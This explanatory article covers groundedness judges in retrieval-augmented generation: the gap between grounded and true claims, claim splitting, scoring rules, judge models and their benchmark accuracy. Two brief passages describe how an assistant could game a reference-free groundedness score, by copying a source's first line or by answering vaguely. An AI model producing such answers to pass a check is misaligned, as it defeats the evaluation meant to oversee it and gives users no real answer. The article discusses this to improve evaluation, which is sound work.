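# Online groundedness judges and the gap between grounded and correct answers

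## Support by the context and truth are different questions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by first fetching relevant passages, from a company's files or from the web, and then having a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write an answer from them. The text that the model receives along with the question is its context. This is usually retrieved passages, but it can also be a single document, the output of a software tool or notes stored from earlier conversations. Without a context, the model has to answer from whatever it retained in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, describes RAG as a move from a closed-book to an open-book setting. Even with a context, language models sometimes add to it or contradict it. Some developers therefore add a second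 model, called a groundedness judge, which reads the context and the answer and returns a verdict, or a score, on whether the context supports the answer.

In an invented example, a customer asks the assistant on a shoe shop's website how returns work. The system fetches the shop's returns page, which has two rules: customers may return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery, and the shop refunds the card used for the purchase. But the shop cut the period to 14 days last month without updating the page. The shop also pays the postage on returns, which the page doesn't mention.

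A judge usually works on claims. A claim is one checkable statement from an answer, worded so that a reader can understand it alone. For example, "you have 30 days" becomes "customers of this shop have 30 days from delivery to return unworn shoes". A claim is grounded when the context supports it, meaning that a reader who accepted the context would accept the claim. It is correct when it is true in the world. A claim can therefore be grounded and correct, only grounded, only correct, or neither.

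| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "We refund the card you paid with." This is on the page, and the shop does it. | "You have 30 days to return the shoes." This is on the page, but the shop now allows 14. |
| Ungrounded | "Return postage is free." The shop does pay it, but the page has nothing about postage. | "You can return shoes you have worn." The page allows only unworn shoes, and so does the shop. |

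A judge that never made a mistake would pass the top row and fail the bottom row, but it could not tell the left column from the right. It would correctly pass the answer that one customer relies on when posting the shoes back on day 20. It would also correctly fail the true and useful sentence about free postage, so another customer would never learn about it.

A correct answer must answer the question as well as make true claims. The AWS documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source text names the capitals of the UK and Japan, the user asks for the capital of Japan, and the response is that the capital of the UK is London. That response is grounded and true, but it doesn't answer the question. A grounding test also misses omissions. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives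 in Zanzibar, counts a response as unsupported if it contradicts the context or adds a clinical claim that the context does not back. An incomplete answer or a refusal to answer is unhelpful but passes, because it invents nothing.

### Where the distinction comes from

The usual reference is *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which examines five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four by neural networks and one by a BBC journalist. In a first round, three annotators read each summary beside its article and marked any words that the article did not support. The team called these hallucinations, intrinsic if they garbled material from the article and extrinsic if they added material from outside it. A summary without marks counted as faithful. In a second round, annotators judged whether the marked summaries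 were nevertheless true, and could consult Wikipedia and Google.

More than 70% of the summaries contained something unsupported, and most of what the machines added was false, though some was true. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but factual. Of the journalists' summaries, 76.9% went beyond the article, and the researchers presumed these to be factual. One dates a London mayoral election to 2016. Like "return postage is free", the date is correct but doesn't appear in the source.

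Maynez and colleagues could not have found the opposite case, a summary that is grounded but false. They left the faithful summaries out of the second round and told annotators to count a summary as false if it contradicted its article, so the article was the standard for both support and truth. Treating the source as true is a fair working assumption for BBC news but a poor one for a returns page that nobody maintains.

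The team also tried replacing the annotators with a model trained to recognise entailment, meaning whether a statement follows from a text. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.431 with the human ratings of faithfulness and 0.264 with the ratings of truth (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation). So the measure of support gave some information about truth, but noticeably less than about support itself.

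*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support as a property called "Attributable to Identified Sources". The system supplies a statement *s* and *P*, some part of a body of text. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, reading *s* as of a stated time.

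The worked example is a chat about George Harrison. A user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". That sentence can't be tested on its own, so the first step is to rewrite it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". The source passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968, so according to the passage, he was 25. Annotators were told to be strict. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail meant a fail, and a single unsupported part was enough to fail the whole output.

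A statement of the form "according to the source, X" can be true even when X is false. "According to the returns page, customers have 30 days" remained true after the shop changed its rule, and will remain true until someone edits the page. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgements of factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures, to be used alongside theirs.

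### The comparison with logic

Logicians have long made the same distinction, between validity and soundness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. In one of its examples, the premises are that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so the conclusion is that all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but the conclusion is absurd. A groundedness judge checks validity, with the context as the premises and the claim as the conclusion. The 30-day answer also follows from a false premise, though a more believable one.

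The ungrounded row corresponds to an invalid argument, which may still have a true conclusion. According to the entry, finding a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not enough to reject the conclusion. Similarly, a failed grounding check shows only that this context does not establish the claim, not that the claim is false.

A grounded claim can be false even when everything in the context is true, because groundedness depends on what a reader would accept, and readers fill gaps from what they already know. Strict validity would rule this out, since a valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, a reader must also know that these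 three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical versions.

A groundedness check can pass a false claim even when the source text is accurate. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on which this is the company's slogan. The slogan is real and the quotation is exact. Human raters marked the answer as supported, although comments left with such ratings suggest that the raters knew the claims were not true. The paper concludes that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

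### Why the online check is a check of support

Developers test RAG systems offline and online. An offline test runs during development on a fixed set of questions. The shoe shop could collect 200 old customer questions, have its staff write down the right answers, and compare the assistant's answers with theirs before launch. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building on language models, describes offline evaluation in its *evaluation concepts* documentation as a run over a dataset of inputs paired with reference outputs. An online check runs on live traffic, either before the answer reaches the user or shortly after.

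A reference answer makes it possible to test truth directly, but live traffic usually has none because the customer has only just asked the question. According to hamel.dev's FAQ for engineers, *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?*, teams therefore rely on evaluators that do not need reference answers, such as a language model acting as judge.

Groundedness can be checked as soon as an answer is generated, because all the inputs are available by then. The check sold by AWS takes the source text, the user's query and the response, all of which the system has just handled. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) shows formally that a checker needs only the evidence and the answer to test whether the evidence supports the answer, and proves under what conditions such a test is computable. Factual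 truth lies outside the model, and in the worst case no signal inside the model can certify it.

In the shop example, the correct answer depends on a decision that management made last month. Neither the answering model nor the judge had access to that decision because it wasn't in the assistant's document store. If it had been, the retrieval step should have fetched it, and the assistant could have answered "14 days". A checker can search other sources, but this takes time and the result is less certain. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) needed labels for both support and truth on claims from RAG answers. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search to assign the first labels, and then people reviewed every claim that the model had marked false or unverifiable.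 On one system's answers, human review raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. The researchers then dropped the claims that nobody could verify. A shop with a customer waiting can't send its answers out for review or leave out the ones that are hard to verify.

Maynez and colleagues noticed at the start that a system can game a measure that doesn't use a reference answer. The first sentence of any document follows from the document, so an assistant that replied to every question by copying the first line of the returns page would have a perfect groundedness record.

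### One property, several names

Papers can use the same word for different properties. "Faithful" is the most common name for "grounded", and both *MAM-AI* and Fadeeva and colleagues use it that way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define it more narrowly. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and the model actually used that document. If a model answers from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a page to cite, the citation is supported but unfaithful. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of this kind. They call support alone "citation correctness", so a citation that is "correct" in their sense can be attached to a false statement.

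The meaning of "grounded" also varies. In *LaMDA*, an account of a Google dialogue model, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) take the responses that make claims about the external world and define groundedness as the share whose claims authoritative external sources can support. They note that grounding in known sources does not guarantee factual accuracy, although requiring authoritative sources brings the measure closer to truth. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a legal sense, which they acknowledge departs from its use in computer science. They call an answer "misgrounded" if its retrieved documents are from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it follows those documents closely.

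Other work makes the same distinction as the four-cell table. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, ties grounding to a knowledge base that the user chooses and factuality to commonly agreed world knowledge. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) tests models with contexts that imply falsehoods, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Every grounded answer in that test is false, so an answer of "Rome" shows that the model used the context. But *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) uses the term "factuality classifier" for a component that checks whether an answer is consistent with the retrieved context.

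"Hallucination" is the least consistently used of these words. Maynez and colleagues apply it to anything unsupported, true or not. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it should apply only to false statements. Magesh and colleagues apply it to answers that are false or that cite a source for something it does not support, and they found that legal publishers used it in other ways. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant answers that sound plausible but are completely false. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

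Product pages add to the confusion by describing a check of support as a check of fact. AWS explains its grounding score as a test of whether a response is "factually accurate based on the source", which means only that the response agrees with the source. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* calls the supplied reference texts "facts", whatever is in them, and requires that they wholly entail every claim. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* offers its service to schools as a way to confirm that answers "are factually accurate", but also advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

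One of the page's own examples shows why that advice matters. A user asks for the current interest rate, the assistant answers 5%, and the source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024. The service flags the answer and rewrites it as "The interest rate is 4.5%", without the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, Microsoft's correction replaces a true answer with a false one that is grounded in the source.

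## How an answer is turned into a groundedness verdict

Many groundedness judges work claim by claim, in a procedure that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed for RAG systems without reference answers. A language model splits the answer into short statements and then decides, for each one, whether it can be inferred from the context. The answer's score is the share of statements that pass:

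F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| is the number the model found to be supported. In other versions, between splitting and scoring, the judge also rewords each claim so that it makes sense alone and selects the part of the context to compare it with.

Ragas is also a software package that researchers still use. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared its scores for 50 answers with those of two people who followed the same instructions. The two people's scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and 0.83 with the Ragas scores.

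### A worked example

Suppose a customer tells the shoe shop's assistant that a pair of boots arrived on 3 March and is too small, and asks whether the boots can go back. The system fetches four sentences from the shop's website:

1. You may return shoes within 30 days of delivery if you have not worn them.
2. We refund the card you paid with.
3. Our warehouse inspects each return within five working days of its arrival.
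4. We issue the refund on the day of the inspection.

The assistant replies that the customer can return the boots until 2 April if they are unworn. It adds that the shop will refund the card used for the purchase within five working days of the boots reaching the warehouse, and that return postage is free. A judge might split this reply into five claims and score them as follows (the scores are also invented).

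| Claim | Support in the context | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the boots, delivered on 3 March, until 2 April. | Sentence 1, after counting 30 days | 0.93 |
| The customer can return the boots only if they are unworn. | Sentence 1 | 0.98 |
| The shop will refund the card that the customer paid with. | Sentence 2 | 0.99 |
| The shop will issue the refund within five working days of the boots reaching the warehouse. | Sentences 3 and 4 together | 0.90 |
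| Return postage is free. | None | 0.05 |

Four of the five claims have support, so the Ragas score is 0.8. The judge could instead take the mean of the five scores, which is 0.77, or the lowest, which is 0.05. It could also fail any answer that contains a failed claim. If the shop set its threshold (the score below which an answer fails) at 0.75, the answer would pass under the Ragas score and the mean, and fail under the other two rules. As before, the postage claim is true, and the first claim is false because the 30-day rule is out of date.

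An unsupported claim lowers the average score less in a longer answer. One among five claims gives 0.8, but one among twenty gives 0.95, even though the customer reads the same unsupported sentence about postage in both cases. Taking the minimum claim score instead avoids this. When the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum is the same as failing the answer if any claim fails. Under either rule, though, every extra claim gives the judge another chance to fail a grounded answer by mistake. A judge that wrongly failed 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, would fail about 10% of fully grounded answers with five claims and 33% of those with twenty.

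*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark of answers written from long documents, fails an answer for a single ungrounded claim. Magesh and colleagues applied a similar rule to legal research tools, but counted only propositions material to the query. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* returns one yes or no for the whole answer, with an explanation that lists the supported and unsupported statements. Google Cloud returns a score that loosely approximates the fraction of supported claims.

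Other rules allow a middle verdict. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, gives 0 for no support, 1 for partial support and 2 for full support, so the assistant's answer would get a 1. *CREDENCE* (2026) separates contradicted claims from those that lack support. It counts the whole as refuted if any part is refuted, and as uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain.

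### Splitting and rewording

A judge can't check a claim that the splitting step leaves out. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares four ways of extracting claims from Microsoft Copilot answers, including the paper's own method, Claimify.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content covered | Sentences without factual claims that the method left alone |
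|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

VeriScore rarely distorted the answer but missed 44% of the checkable content, and any unsupported claim there would have reached the user unchecked. DnD missed the least, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer, so a judge could fail the assistant for something it never wrote. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends dropping such claims before scoring. DnD and SAFE also extracted claims from nearly every sentence that had none, probably because their prompts have no instructions for that case.

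It is also unclear how finely to split an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, and further into claims such as "California exists". The choice affects the score, so a groundedness score of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows how the judge splits. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) splits "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three statements, one each for the country, the city and the year. If the context gives 1879 and a birthplace in Germany, the score is 1/3. Keeping the city and country together would make it 1/2, and treating the whole sentence as one claim, as Google Cloud does, would make it 0. On real data, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* found that a similar fraction,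 computed for the same set of biographies, also changed with the splitting method.

Rewording a claim can change its meaning. To turn "you can return them until 2 April" into a claim that stands alone, the judge needs the customer's question, because only the question mentions boots and 3 March. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it can look false if the checker finds evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare.

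The two researchers measured how often this matters by adding the missing details to each claim and checking it again. The verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. They ran a new web search for each version of a claim, so some verdicts changed because the search results differed. A groundedness judge works from a fixed context, so this problem should affect it less.

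Claimify drops a sentence if its meaning is unclear even with the surrounding text. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, a reader may not know who "they" are, which policy is meant or which year. Dropping the sentence avoids a guess but leaves it unchecked.

### Whether splitting is worth the trouble

A judge can instead give one verdict on the whole answer, which takes less compute. Jacovi and colleagues tested both methods on 402 answers with human labels. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer as a whole, it passed 94% of the ungrounded answers and failed 1% of the grounded ones. When prompted to go sentence by sentence, it passed only 32% of the ungrounded answers but failed 17% of the grounded ones. The two other judge models also passed fewer ungrounded answers and failed more grounded ones with the sentence-by-sentence prompt.

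Es and colleagues had earlier found evidence in favour of splitting answers into statements. They gave their judge pairs of answers, one written with a Wikipedia page and one without it, and asked which was better grounded. The judge agreed with human annotators on 95% of pairs when it assessed each statement separately, and on 72% when it gave each answer a single score out of ten. The test was fairly easy, since the pages covered events after the answering model's training data ended.

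The evidence for splitting sentences further is weaker. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller specialised models when the judge broke each claim into its atomic facts. Each claim typically contained two to four facts, so the computation increased by the same factor. Yet a judge can pass a compound claim because only part of it is well supported. *CREDENCE* describes cases in which evidence for two parts of a claim outweighed a contradiction of the third, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same error where its splitter had left a complex statement whole.

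Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators highlighted the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each one. Splitting helped significantly only when each small claim came with its own evidence. When the model saw the full block of evidence repeated after every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse. The same problem may affect Ragas, which also gives the judge the whole context, though the study tested rumours rather than RAG answers.

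### Finding the right part of the context

Models make mistakes when selecting evidence for each claim. Es and colleagues found that ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the sentences needed to answer a question, especially from a long context. Some contexts are also too long for the judge to read at once. Jacovi and colleagues note that specialised checking models tend to accept only short texts. Google Cloud accepts up to 200 reference texts of 10,000 characters each, but recommends breaking large texts into smaller ones.

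A developer can cut a long context into pieces, have the judge compare the claim with each piece and keep the highest score. This fails when the support is spread over several pieces. In the shop example, the five-day limit is in sentence 3 and the refund is in sentence 4. If the cut falls between them, neither piece supports the whole refund claim, so it fails even though the full context supports it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) addresses this by having judge models vote separately on whether two documents jointly support a claim.

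### Contradictions, numbers and negations

Once the judge has a claim and some text, it needs a rule for when the claim fails. In the four-claims-out-of-five calculation, a claim fails if the context doesn't support it. DeepEval, another software package, fails a claim only if the context contradicts it. Under that rule, the assistant's answer scores 5 out of 5, because the website has no information about postage and so doesn't contradict the claim about it.

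*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answers written from retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on DeepEval's measure, while answers written without context scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict.

Numerical claims are hard to check because their support often has to be calculated. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, found comparisons especially difficult because a checker has to find several quantities and then reason over them. Splitting the claims raised the score on that benchmark by 31.6%, although some claims were split too finely or too coarsely and got the wrong verdict. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), however, found that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the fact at issue.

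Negative claims raise a different problem because few documents list everything that is not the case. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark of conversations about reference documents and uses a model to check that the conversations are grounded. The prompt instructs this model not to extract negative claims unless the context directly contradicts them. This avoids many needless failures but makes the verdict depend on wording. If the document doesn't mention return postage, the positive claim "return postage is free" fails, while "you don't have to pay for return postage" would not be checked.

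### How much inference to allow

A judge needs a rule for how much inference to allow when deciding whether a claim is "supported". A strict prompt from *FBS* (2026) tells the judge to use no outside knowledge and to mark a claim as unclear or unsupported unless the evidence explicitly supports it. Tang and colleagues use a lenient prompt that counts as grounded any "reasonable inferences or synthesis across multiple context statements", even if no single sentence contains the claim.

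Without the sentence about postage, the assistant's answer has four claims, and all of them pass under the lenient prompt. Under a literal reading of the strict prompt, two of them fail, because the context contains neither the date 2 April nor a sentence promising a refund within five days of arrival. The Ragas score falls from 1 to 0.5, and the strict judge would block the answer even though all it adds to the context is a count of days for the customer.

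Lenient rules are weak because "reasonable" can be interpreted too broadly. In an example from Ragas' documentation page *Faithfulness*, the user asks when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer is 15 January 1967. The context gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions a Super Bowl, yet the answer scores 1.0. Accepting the answer requires already knowing that both names refer to the same game, which they do. But a judge allowed to fill gaps from memory can fill them wrongly, and then its verdict no longer shows what the context supports.

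*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) counts a statement as grounded if the context directly supports it or if it is a valid deduction from the context alone. By this definition, working out 2 April from the delivery date and the 30-day rule would pass, and the Super Bowl answer would fail. This seems the most defensible definition for a judge that tests the context, although applying it is harder than searching for a matching sentence.

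### Answers with nothing to check

Some responses, such as a greeting or "Sorry, I can't help with that," contain no claims. The Ragas formula then divides zero by zero, so these responses need a separate scoring rule. Google Cloud marks a sentence such as "Here is what I found." as needing no check. Magesh and colleagues recorded groundedness as not applicable when a legal tool refused or gave an unhelpful response. The prompt in *CanLegalRAGBench* assigns an empty response a 0.

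Jacovi and colleagues worried that models could score well by being vague. In one of their examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the model answers, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." In their method, a separate judge first decides whether the response addresses the request. A response that doesn't counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. Depending on the scoring rule, the same evasive reply can raise an assistant's average, lower it or leave it unchanged.

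Some refusals contain the claim that the information is missing. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that its references did not mention when the Circus Maximus was built, but the context had the words "Built in Old Kingdom era".

### Chains of reasoning

That sentence about the Circus Maximus came from the middle of a longer piece of reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a judge can check each one. GRACE is a benchmark for this kind of checking. Pham and colleagues ask whether the context supports each step, which they distinguish from whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

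Ten models answered questions from four datasets. Two datasets require linking facts across Wikipedia passages, and two consist of logic problems from exams. The models produced about 160,000 reasoning chains with over 640,000 steps, and three judge models labelled every step. All three agreed on 79.2% of the steps. The test set consists of 437 chains, with 2,044 steps, that were picked because the judges disagreed on them. Pairs of human annotators labelled these independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

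The team identified eight types of error by clustering some 30,000 written criticisms of faulty steps. Several are faulty inferences rather than invented facts. In one chain, the model read in the context that "almost all" advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas and concluded that every advance does. In another, it turned a rule that a group must be united to influence legislation into a claim that a group must be unable to unite to have influence.

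Between 29% and 49% of steps in the test set were ungrounded, depending on the dataset. The team chose difficult cases, so these rates are not typical of ordinary output. The final answer was still correct in 49.5% of the chains with at least one ungrounded step.

Some models reached the right answer using outside knowledge. Asked about the airport serving a footballer's club, one model added from memory that the club's home, Bromma, is a district of Stockholm. This is true and led to the right airport, but the references did not contain it. Other models made mistakes and then corrected them. In a logic problem about a seller who knew "very little" about a bicycle's condition, one model first accepted that the seller had committed fraud, then noticed that the rule for fraud required the seller to know of the defect. A judge that applied the any-failure rule to every step would fail both chains,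 and in the bicycle problem it would block a good answer because of a mistake the model had already corrected.

The best judge model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of 81.5 at labelling steps (F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). When the researchers removed the descriptions of the error types from the prompt and asked only for a verdict on each step, one model's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and another's from 74.6 to 68.7. Judging one step at a time instead of the whole chain at once made the first of these two models much worse and the second slightly better, so the gain from sentence-by-sentence judging in Jacovi and colleagues' test may not carry over to chains.

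Pham and colleagues also used step verdicts in training. When they rewarded a small model (1.7 billion parameters) only for correct final answers, its answers improved, but the share of steps that a judge model scored as grounded fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded grounded steps, that share rose to 74.6% and the answers improved further.

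## The models used as judges and how accurate they are

A developer can use a large general model such as GPT-4o as the judge, or a much smaller model trained only for judging. Developers usually choose a small one because it costs less. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces a public ranking of judges, notes that a long answer needs many separate checks, so verifying it with GPT-4 can easily cost ten times as much as writing it. Small trained judges do about as well as large general ones on the standard tests, but results on code, arithmetic and very long documents are less reassuring.

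### What each kind reads and returns

An older kind of judge is an encoder, a model that computes numbers for each token of a text (a word or part of a word) and writes nothing. Developers train encoders on labelled examples of entailment. AlignScore, with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reads a context and a claim and returns one score. Luna, which Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2025), in *Luna*, built from an entailment model of 440 million parameters, gives each token of the answer its own probability of support. It reads a long context in windows, each together with the question and the whole answer. If p_ij is the probability for token j when Luna reads window i, the score for the answer is

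P = min over j of (max over i of p_ij)

Luna takes each token's highest score from any window, then gives the answer the score of its lowest-scoring token. This helps with claims like the shop assistant's refund claim, which needed two sentences of the context to support it, because Luna can find support for some words in one window and for the rest in another.

LettuceDetect also scores tokens, but its developers trained it on answers in which people had marked the unsupported words. Given the shop assistant's reply, it should mark only "return postage is free". *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version, a small generative model that quotes each unsupported passage and labels it as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or an invented reference.

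Other small generative models return a verdict on a claim. MiniCheck-7B (7 billion parameters) gives only the verdict. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) outputs yes or no and can write out its reasoning first. Lynx and HallOumi are also open models of this type. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge with 4 billion parameters that reasons, labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated" and justifies the label from the context. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a model that does much the same with 1 billion.

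A large general model can judge groundedness without being trained for the job if its prompt contains the context, the answer and a definition of "supported". The prompt can also include worked examples. *GSAR* (2026) mentions one such judge, FaithJudge, which refers to a pool of errors that people have labelled. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text.

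A probe doesn't ask a language model for a verdict at all. It is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each of its layers. Earlier probes read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they couldn't work with a model whose owner keeps its internals private. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use a second model, the observer, which reads the context, the question and the finished answer. Their probe takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle, averages them over the tokens of the answer, rescales them and compresses the result to 512 numbers, x. It then computes

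P(ungrounded) = σ(w · x + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The compression keeps the probe from memorising its training data. With default settings and no compression, the probe separated its training answers almost perfectly and did clearly worse on new ones, though tuning a penalty on large weights worked just as well.

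### How developers make training pairs

Training a judge requires thousands of contexts paired with labelled claims or answers. People labelled the 15,090 answers that Rathmayr and colleagues used. Human labelling is expensive, so MiniCheck-7B and HalluGuard were trained on pairs written by other models.

For HalluGuard, Bergeron and colleagues filtered 250,000 English web pages down to 86,024. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, so that the data would include more than web prose, and then wrote one claim about it. Half of the claims were meant to be grounded in the page, a quarter to contradict it, and a quarter to add outside information. In the paper's example, the page reports that strong international sales have pushed Apple shares to a record. The contradictory claim is that the shares fell sharply, and the claim with added information attributes the rise to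 demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets. Each claim is labelled by the type the model was asked to write, so nobody has to label the claims afterwards.

Models don't always follow instructions, so the team had a second model, Qwen3-32B, judge every pair and dropped those where its verdict differed from the intended label. To teach HalluGuard good reasoning, the team also compared Qwen3-32B's reasoning with that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and kept an example only if two other models preferred Qwen3-32B's. The team trained HalluGuard on the remaining 75,360 examples to favour Qwen3-32B's reasoning over the smaller model's.

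Kovács and colleagues start from a correct answer and have a model make one or two small edits. In a coding example, the edit introduces a nonexistent function name, `set_active_device`, and the label covers exactly those characters. About half of the attempted edits to code failed the automatic checks, sometimes because the "invented" name was already in the context.

Bergeron and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from the ones that models make unprompted. Belyi and colleagues avoided this problem by having two models answer questions normally, then having GPT-4-turbo mark whatever the context did not support. GPT-4-turbo's labels matched human judgement on 93% of answers. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives labels by matching the names, numbers and phrases in an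 answer to the retrieved text.

### The test sets

RAGTruth has nearly 18,000 answers by six models from 2023, and human annotators marked every unsupported passage in them. The answers are replies to questions, news summaries and texts written from structured data. In the test portion, 34.9% of the 2,700 answers contain something unsupported. The rate is 9.3% for GPT-4 and 55.8% for Mistral 7B.

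LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets, including RAGTruth split into claims, and has 29,320 test claims. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of ungrounded claims that the judge rejects) and specificity (the share of grounded claims that it passes). A judge that passed everything would score 50%. The ranking averages the eleven results with equal weight, so the 358 claims in the smallest dataset count as much as the 16,371 from RAGTruth.

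LLM-AggreFact describes its annotators as experts but does not report how often they agreed, so it is hard to know what a perfect judge would score. Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 30,400 development claims and found that its verdicts differed from about 21% of the labels, but they did not investigate how many of those labels were wrong. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, both small and large judges score about 60%, which suggests a problem with the labels or the claims.

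A newer benchmark by Kovács and colleagues adds 74,285 examples from code, the output of developer tools, and structured documents. Most of its labels come directly from the planted edits, but the researchers reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set. A model flagged possible problems, and the researchers resolved them. They kept 2,015 examples and corrected the boundaries of 235 marked passages.

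### Scores on the standard tests

The table gives balanced accuracy for selected judges. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) took the figures for the first three, all decision models, from the public ranking and rechecked them on 15 November 2026. The other figures are from Bergeron and colleagues, who ran the Qwen models and HalluGuard themselves and took the rest from the ranking.

| Judge | Parameters | All eleven datasets | RAGTruth claims |
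|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% | 87.3% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 32 billion | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | not public | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | not public | 75.9% | 84.3% |
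| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 405 billion | 74.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 4 billion | 73.8% | 83.7% |

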